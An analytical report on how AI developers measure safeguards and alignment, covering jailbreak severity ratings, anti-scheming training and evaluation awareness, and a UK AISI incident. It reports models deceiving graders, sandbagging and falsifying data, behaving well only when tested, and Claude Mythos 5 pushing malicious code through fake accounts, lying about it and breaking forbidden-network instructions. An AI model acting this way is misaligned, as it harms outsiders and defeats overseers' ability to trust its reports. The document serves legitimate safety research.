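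The comparison with software also suggests a limit of severity scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers the lessons of three systems for assessing software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams came to use several systems because severity alone was a poor guide to which flaws were urgent.

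### Severity and effectiveness

A severity rating describes a single jailbreak, but a safeguard's effectiveness depends on how many jailbreaks exist, how hard they are to find and how much harm people can do with them before the developer reacts. Suppose experts attack one company's model for 2,000 hours and find a single CJS-3 jailbreak, while another company's testers find a CJS-1 jailbreak in the first hour and stop testing. The second company's worst known jailbreak is rated less severe, but its safeguards may well be weaker.

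Ratings could become part of a measurement if developers also published how much effort testers spent finding the jailbreaks. A table showing how many jailbreaks testers found at each severity level, and after how many expert hours, would be far more informative than a statement that nobody found a universal one. Safeguards that let through only trivial material would get credit for it, and readers could see whether serious jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. Developers that run bounties already have most of the records needed.

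Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, uses the new terms more loosely. Anthropic lists the four axes and reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5, but does not rate the individual findings its testers reported.

This is also a weaker statement than the one in June. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. A universal jailbreak that a specialist team took several weeks to find and kept confidential would score zero for discoverability, so it might not count as critical. Anthropic may not know of any such jailbreak, but the new statement could still be true if it did.

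### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic also changed which requests it permits. Fable 5.1 lets any user search for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocks searches in compiled programs, where the person searching is more likely to be an attacker. Its policy also permits inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability but are not a working exploit. Much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June would therefore no longer require a jailbreak.

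The change seems reasonable, given how many other models can do the same work, but it makes versions harder to compare. A developer can reduce the number of jailbreaks by forbidding less, so anyone comparing the robustness of two versions has to test both against the same list of forbidden tasks.

The newer card has a better measure of false positives. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of them each set of classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. Unlike the launch figure of 95%, this measure has the right denominator, defensive sessions, although it relies on the language model's classification of them.

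Outside testers had less success than in June. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. A second firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Anthropic had changed the tasks since June and rerun the older models, so the new results are comparable with each other but not with the earlier 5%.

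Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work and that in the other ten the testers had obtained only pieces of help that its policy allows. Four of those ten sessions still ended in a working exploit, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

Whether these four count as failures depends on how much Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic writes that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. It did not test this by giving the weaker model the same four tasks alone, the kind of comparison it ran for Amazon's finding in June, so the claim that Fable 5.1 added nothing is a prediction.

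### Claims of a universal jailbreak

Pliny's claim remains disputed. Anthropic objected that the classifiers were still working, which matters because they are the main defence against the most dangerous requests. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and the screenshots alone can't settle the dispute. An independent tester could check the claim properly by running the method on a fixed set of harmful tasks and counting how many it unlocked.

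It would also need a cut-off. Anthropic's launch post defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets people use the model as if it had no safeguards, while its system card used the term for one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". Neither definition gives a number of tasks or a success rate, whereas FAR.AI uses a 75% cut-off.

Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it restored access on 1 July. The most serious progress confirmed by a named tester is the AI Security Institute's partial jailbreak of Fable 5. In June, the institute was modifying that attack to try to complete longer tasks. It is unclear from Anthropic's September statement about critical jailbreaks whether the institute succeeded.

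## OpenAI and Apollo's test of training against scheming

Alignment interventions are harder to test than misuse safeguards. When a red teamer gets past a misuse safeguard, a qualified person can confirm the failure by reading the harmful answer. But a model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only during the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran into this problem in a joint study published in September 2025.

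Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The models of 2025 didn't pursue coherent hidden goals over long periods, so the researchers counted a simpler behavior, covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. In one test, OpenAI's o3 had to grade a record of itself deliberately doing badly on an earlier test, knowing that an honest grade would stop its deployment. In rare cases, it accepted the developers' assurance that nobody could check its reasoning and gave a false grade.

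### How the training works

The researchers started with o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models already in public use. They applied deliberative alignment, a technique that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it can't do a task within the rules.

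Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk by one of the Apollo researchers, describes the steps:

1. The researchers show the model the rules and a set of tasks. They keep the attempts in which it acts honestly and cites the rules in its reasoning.
2. They train the model to reproduce those attempts without seeing the rules, so that it has to recall them.
3. They add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes. They reward only its actions, because rewarding honest-looking reasoning could teach it to hide dishonest reasoning.

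The training tasks were narrow. Some could be finished only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and say why. Others looked almost identical but could be finished honestly, which kept the model from learning to refuse everything.

### Results on unfamiliar tests

The researchers then ran 26 evaluations containing more than 180 simulated situations, all different in kind from the tasks the models had trained on. Different people had built the evaluations, using different methods, to cover behaviour such as sabotage, lying about facts and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

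| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models. According to Hobbhahn, about six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind every flagged case and counted only those in which the model clearly meant to deceive. A looser count would roughly double all the rates.

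OpenAI also tried the trained model on Chat Deception, a set of conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. In a typical failure, the model claims to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. Deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that this reduction isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it scores this test differently, and it says it doesn't fully understand why this one is smaller. Chat Deception is still better evidence of what the training would do for ordinary users, because it is closer to how they use the model.

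Some of the remaining failures were serious. Sometimes the models reasoned as if the rules did not exist. Sometimes they cited a rule and lied anyway, and very rarely they made up a rule that permitted lying. The low failure rates cover only the kinds of situation the testers thought of. FAR.AI's searches for jailbreaks have the same limit.

The effect faded a little with further training. The researchers gave the trained o4-mini additional reinforcement learning, mostly on coding, with more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the share of cases in which the model cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. It is encouraging that the effect faded only a little, but because it can fade, a developer should measure it on the finished model.

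### Honest only when tested

A model could have scored well on the 26 evaluations because it had learned not to deceive people, or because it had learned to be honest only when a situation looks like a test of honesty. The second kind of model would still deceive people in real use.

The trained models mentioned being tested more often, as the table shows. The researchers counted only explicit statements, such as a remark that the task was probably a test of alignment, and ignored vague references to a simulation. Hobbhahn (2025) explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that they had removed this sort of reasoning from the training examples, and that it increased anyway. A separate OpenAI training run aimed only at capabilities had a larger effect, raising the rate from 2.0% to 20.6%.

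The researchers edited o3's reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. When they removed every trace of this idea from reasoning that had mentioned a test and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted the idea into reasoning that lacked it, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Awareness of being tested therefore lowers the measured rate of covert actions, and the training had increased that awareness.

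### How much awareness could explain

Hobbhahn thinks awareness of being tested very likely can't explain the whole improvement, but gives no exact share. The published figures give a rough upper limit on the effect of awareness that the models put into words. If the trained o3 would otherwise have acted covertly every time it mentioned a test, its rate of covert actions would have been at most 4.9% (0.4% plus 4.5%), compared with 13% before training. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. Even on this extreme assumption, about two-thirds of o3's improvement and one-third of o4-mini's must have another cause.

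Awareness of being tested probably contributed much less. Removing the idea of a test raised o3's covert actions by 11 percentage points in the affected cases. If that effect also holds after training, awareness in 4.5% of cases would account for only about half a point of the 12.6-point fall in the overall rate.

A model can also recognise a test without writing that down. In the editing experiments, awareness reduced covert actions by between a quarter and a half, whereas the training reduced them by 97%. So even if the trained o3 silently recognised every test, awareness with that effect wouldn't explain the whole reduction either. The experiments may understate the effect, though, because deleting the visible reasoning could have left some hidden awareness in place. The training could also have strengthened the models' reaction to a suspected test, until they were honest nearly every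 time they suspected one. The published rates can't rule this out.

The improvement on Chat Deception is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading, since its conversations look more like ordinary use. The training seems likely to have made the models more honest in general, though possibly by much less than thirtyfold.

### Why alignment interventions lack baselines

The design of a drug trial would deal with much of this. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive the drug or a placebo, and ideally neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. Patients may still change their behaviour because they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect), but this should affect both groups about equally and so cancel out when the groups are compared.

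OpenAI and Apollo had a rough control group, since they gave the same tests to o3 and o4-mini without the extra training. But the extra training made the models better at noticing that they were being tested. The equivalent of the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behavior because they are observed, was therefore stronger in the trained models and doesn't cancel out in the comparison. Both o3 and o4-mini had also already been through OpenAI's normal alignment training, so the comparison shows what the new training added but not how much the normal training had achieved.

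Many alignment interventions don't get even this much comparison. One reason is that serious failures are rare in ordinary work. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. With a tenth as many tasks, the expected counts would have been about 3 and 7, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Researchers test models in situations designed to encourage scheming so that they see enough failures to count, but the failure rate then depends on how strong the encouragement is. The 13% rate for o3 is therefore not an estimate of how often it deceived its users. Nobody knows the true rate of scheming in ordinary use, because successful scheming is by definition hard to detect.

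Developers also seldom publish results for a copy of the model that skipped the intervention. They usually compare a new model with the previous one, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol. OpenAI changed many things between the two, from the mix of pre-training data to the way it graded answers during reinforcement learning, so the drop in flags can't be credited to any one change. When alignment work runs through the whole of training, there is no earlier version without it to test, and training a second frontier model without it would be extremely expensive. But a developer can save a copy of the model before one specific stage and compare it with the model after that stage, as in the o3 study.

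Another option is to train a model to misbehave in a known way and then try to remove that behavior. OpenAI and Apollo trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, which they called GPT-5, and then applied the anti-scheming training. The model became much less likely to attempt sabotage, and when it did, it sometimes announced the plan and sent emails about it afterwards. The researchers still found cases of secret sabotage when they did more red teaming.

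However, the researchers had not taught the model to resist the intervention, and Apollo Research notes that a model that realised it was being trained to drop its goal might pretend to comply and keep the goal. A goal that developed over a long training run might also be harder to remove than one that researchers added at the end. Success with a planted goal is a reasonable minimum requirement for an alignment intervention, but weak evidence that the intervention would work on a natural one.

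### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Models' awareness of being evaluated has become a bigger problem since the o3 study. When Apollo tested Astra before its release, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100 (36%). Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

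Counting explicit mentions gives only a lower bound on awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) instead showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Given a random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The results depend somewhat on the questions used, since a set that works well for one model can do little better than chance on another. The benchmark also measures how well models can recognize tests when asked, which gives little evidence of how often they think about tests unprompted.

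Fewer mentions of testing can also be ambiguous. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked o3 from a late stage of its capabilities training to its release. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety-related logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

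Some researchers try to remove a model's awareness of being tested by suppressing the internal signals that accompany it, then check whether behaviour gets worse. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in this approach. Suppressing 5,000 neurons linked to these signals in the open model QwQ-32B nearly eliminated mentions of testing and also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. But the loss of those mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusing. A tester who didn't know this would attribute the fall to reduced awareness, when the intervention had partly caused it by damaging the safeguard.

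The effect of suppressing awareness also varies between models and behaviours. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in one Llama-based model barely changed its self-preservation score, while strengthening awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. A correction for awareness that suits one test may therefore not suit another.

A more promising method changes what a model believes its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. A model that is honest for its own reasons should behave much the same in both copies, so a large gap in behavior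 suggests it is trying to please the grader. The gap was small for an early version of o3 and large for a late one, both from before o3's safety training.

Nobody knows the true motives of a real model, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that they or others had trained to favour a particular authority or to cheat for reward. In their main check, the method identified the right authority. They didn't report results for the models with anti-scheming training. Running the method on those models would directly test whether they are honest only when they think someone is grading honesty.

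Testers can also make tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two ways to do so. In one, the program that simulates the environment drafts several versions of each step and revises them using feedback from a copy of the model under test. In the other, the model runs inside the kind of software that real coding agents use. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. Hobbhahn expects gains of this kind to have an "expiration date", because more capable models will learn to recognize the better tests.

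Replaying real work is the most realistic option so far, though models still sometimes notice that they are being tested. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI therefore repeated its comparison using only the tasks in which neither model had shown awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set, so its advantage evidently isn't explained by the awareness it expressed in its reasoning. Any developer that can read its model's reasoning could report the same check.

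Awareness of being tested may also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may misbehave more freely. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) raises this possibility about simulations of a real incident. Testers therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the one they measured.

### Ten failures with a measurable baseline

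Many alignment failures are easier to measure than scheming. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten of them in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception under pressure and making claims that a source doesn't support. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce each failure in small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters).

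Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and got back a score from a separate program. For each benchmark, the score was

(trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means that the failure has disappeared from the benchmark. The untrained model is built into the formula, which makes a missing baseline impossible. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, and it drops to zero if any one of them fails to improve.

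The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements mostly generalised to open-ended conversations with an AI auditor and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. Developers that rely on a single safety score may face the same problem.

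The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which those researchers made proposals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

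The methods made the small models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The scores don't reflect this decline. The methods still passed the study's capability check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also tried a production model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. They had the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for it, and rejected any data that made the model more aware of being evaluated. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This shows that Anthropic can compare a partly trained frontier model with the finished one, but the score covers only the ten failures, so it doesn't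 show that the two versions are about equally safe.

Developers could already publish how often failures like these occur with and without an intervention, measured on tests that nobody used for training. This would take some computing time and might embarrass them.

The conditions that made this possible are missing for scheming. Chen and colleagues paired each failure with a small model that had plenty of room to improve, and dropped any pairing in which the model was already close to perfect. A developer worried about rare sabotage by its newest model can't substitute a model that sabotages more often. There is also no benchmark for the agents to optimise against. If researchers built one that models could recognise, the agents might find methods that make models honest only when they are being tested, unless the researchers also checked whether models recognised the test without saying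 so.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on questions with no clear way to check the answers could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. The success on ten measurable failures does little to settle that worry, because a separate program could score every attempt. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new failures by scoring its forecasts against the failures of earlier models. That might work for failures that someone eventually noticed, but the training data would include no examples of those that stayed hidden.

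## A real alignment failure in a UK government test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. Models that AISI was testing for hacking ability had been acting against real people and organisations that had no part in the test. Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. Anthropic had released it to selected organisations less than seven weeks earlier and had rated its alignment risk as very low. The incident allows a rare comparison between what alignment tests had suggested and what a model did, because alignment failures only occasionally come to light.

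### The attack on a software project

UK AISI gave the models a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the goal is to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* states that it ran the challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. The models were not told to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, which leaves one run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

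XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then decided, without properly checking, that its target used software from a public project. It submitted malicious code to that project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

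AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. Some versions of the challenge also had faulty instructions that prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum writes that the model tried the forbidden network anyway in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with those instructions. These conditions don't explain why a model attacked strangers once it could reach them.

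### What Anthropic had said beforehand

Anthropic began publishing judgements of this kind of risk in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, and concluded that it "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk" (quoted by Redwood Research, a safety research organisation).

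The summary of the June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June Anthropic corrected this to "very low", the rating already given in the body of the card. Neither label came with an observable rate that a later incident could contradict.

There had been warning signs. Anthropic later pointed out that its system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. In a simulated business, Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had called price-fixing unethical, then justified it and did it anyway. In earlier tests by the AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview had continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. An agent had also put pressure on a software maintainer before. In a post about simulated misbehaviour, Anthropic (2026) recalls an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code.

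No published test would have led AISI to expect attacks on outsiders in roughly one run in five. Anthropic did know about some of the gaps in its testing, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic acknowledged in its April assessment that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour had appeared only in monitored internal use, and that long runs on a network were hard to test in a short time.

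Anthropic found four other incidents in its own hacking tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic wrote of these incidents in September that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested a hacking exercise that had signs of being both simulated and real and had no intended solution within the permitted scope, but it has since added a test of this kind. AISI's exercise combined a simulated network with the real internet, and its faulty versions put the intended solution out of bounds.

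Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was published after the July incident, so it doesn't count as a forecast, but it shows how the company reasons about misalignment risk. Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It judges it very unlikely that its tests missed severe pervasive misalignment, and it judges the expected harm from the context-dependent kind to be low. It lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and the July attack looks like an example of this.

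Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers in that position can find weak reasoning, but they are unlikely to find conduct that the company's tests missed.

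### Telling the model that its target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it honestly mistook them for characters, better information should have stopped the attack. UK AISI tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report behind its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

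When a run gets too long for a model's working memory, the model continues from a summary of its progress. AISI took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was live. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with realistic responses supplied by a simulator that had no internet access. AISI ran 25 samples at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

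Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples AISI observed with all 16 in place, which suggests a true rate of at least about 88% by the rule of three. AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing, as well as carrying one out. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut the count to 3 of 25, so the model responded far more to a direct order than to facts about who would get hurt. That count still suggests a true rate between 3% and 31%.

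AISI also stopped Mythos 5 at the same point and asked it about the situation. After about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but its rate of attack didn't change. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When AISI simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

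This result casts doubt on any alignment test that consists of asking a model what it would do or whether an action is wrong, because Mythos 5 could pass such a test and then do what it had just described as harmful.

The model gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human developers use such assistants. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a fake environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. AISI found 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and the model used none of them to argue that the maintainer was real.

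The longer an attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. AISI had another model assess what Mythos 5 had learned during 25 attacks. That model judged that in 18 of them the evidence pointed away from any connection between the maintainer and the exercise, and that it pointed towards a connection in only one.

AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but it has no direct evidence about the training. AISI's replays were also simulations, so a model that suspected it was in a simulation was right. This is less of a concern for Mythos 5, which in only 9% of the replays considered whether its tool results were simulated.

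Anthropic eventually reached a similar view of the Python incident. In July it attributed that incident and two others mainly to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

### Lower attack rates in newer models

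AISI then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and AISI counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
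| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The low rates may understate how often these models would attack in other conditions. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, so it might attack if the opportunity were easier. Opus 4.8 reached the length limit in 153 of its 200 runs, and AISI thinks longer runs could have produced more attacks. Astra's 32% may instead be too high, since in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

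The newer Claude models had a lower attack rate than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often. Because training and test recognition changed together, we can't tell from the attack rate how much each contributed.

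Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected a test, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5. It would then have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%. That share is high enough to make some real improvement plausible. The model could still have been that suspicious, because some suspicion may have gone unstated, and the training may itself have taught it to treat a strange hacking exercise as a trap.

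The newer models look much worse in Anthropic's own replication than in the other test. In a simulated version of the Python incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic adds that the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The two tests use different scenarios and count different things, so the 30% and 0.3% figures don't contradict each other. But if a developer published only one of them, readers' impression of Mythos 5.1 would depend heavily on which one it chose.

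A smaller experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence about training. It found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test held back from training. Unlike the comparison between model versions, this experiment isolates one change, but it measures reasoning rather than attacks. Repeating it with the 100 AISI scenarios, and separately reporting the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, would come closer to settling the disagreement.

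### What one incident can validate

A single failure is enough to refute the idea that Anthropic's pre-release tests would reveal misconduct this serious. It doesn't refute the "very low" rating, at least if that refers to the risk of catastrophe, as it did in the pilot report. Almost any event short of a catastrophe, including an unsuccessful attack on one software project, is compatible with a very low risk of one, so the rating is hard to validate.

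We also can't use the incident to estimate how often this behaviour would occur in ordinary use. It occurred in nine of 43 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%, but those runs involved a hacking task, with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards off. Mythos 5's rate was 60% in AISI's scenarios, about 80% in Anthropic's replication and 100% in the replays that started mid-attack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to hack anything, which seems reasonable, but these experiments didn't test it.

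AISI's 100 simulated scenarios did get the models' order right, with Mythos 5 well above GPT-5.6 Sol, as in the original runs (9 of 43 against 1 of 35). AISI designed the scenarios after the incident and modelled them on it, so this match is a check that the simulation resembles the incident, and only weak evidence that it would predict a different one.

Real incidents are also useful test cases for other safeguards, because investigators already know the right answer. Anthropic ran its safeguards on the records of the three incidents it had studied most closely. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Python attack, because it too accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation. For the same reason, AISI recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says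 its environment isn't real.

### Keeping a record of predictions

Companies have started to publish incidents more regularly. OpenAI posts misalignment notices, and Anthropic is setting up a process with criteria for what it will report and when. These records mostly lack a prediction to compare them with.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic could have named a situation, such as a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and forecast how often the model would act against outsiders. If it had forecast 1%, AISI's 43 runs should have produced less than one such case on average. Nine such cases would have clearly refuted the forecast, even with so few runs. OpenAI already forecasts common failures this way by replaying conversations, but someone has to think of the rarer situations before anyone can make forecasts about them.

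The record would also need to give the number of runs in which the model could have misbehaved, how often it did, and which safeguards were on. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its own and found four, involving seven runs. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, and the rate can't be compared directly with 9 in 43.

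It would also have to state how thoroughly anyone had searched for incidents. Otherwise, the developer that searches least carefully will appear to have the best-behaved models. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, and AISI found its own because of a data transfer, not an alignment test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

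## Whether missing methods explain the missing arguments

Before the incident in the UK government's test, Anthropic had called Claude Mythos 5's alignment risk "very low" without giving a rate that anyone could check. It may have had no sound way to estimate one, or it may have preferred not to commit to one. Either reason could explain most of the arguments that developers leave unpublished. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can look at what it publishes, what it pays for and whom it gives access to.

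### The case that the methods are missing

In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its member companies build and assess safeguards. A developer may measure how often a classifier misses harmful requests, then test the whole system with its own staff, hired red teams, outside researchers or bug bounties. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that any errors overstate the risk. Some developers had begun to explore ways of turning test results into estimates of the remaining risk, much as Clymer and colleagues propose. The Forum cites Anthropic's 2025 report on its biological safeguards as an example of a documented argument.

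The Forum writes that, for training models to behave well, the field "currently lacks reliable methods to assess alignment effectiveness". Its list of unfinished work includes standard tests for safeguards, evaluations that still work on models capable of deception, and validation against realistic threats. Outsiders ran into the same problems. Uuk and colleagues gave none of 19 misalignment studies a high rating for whether its findings hold in real deployment, and Apollo Research couldn't draw a conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's alignment from its own tests.

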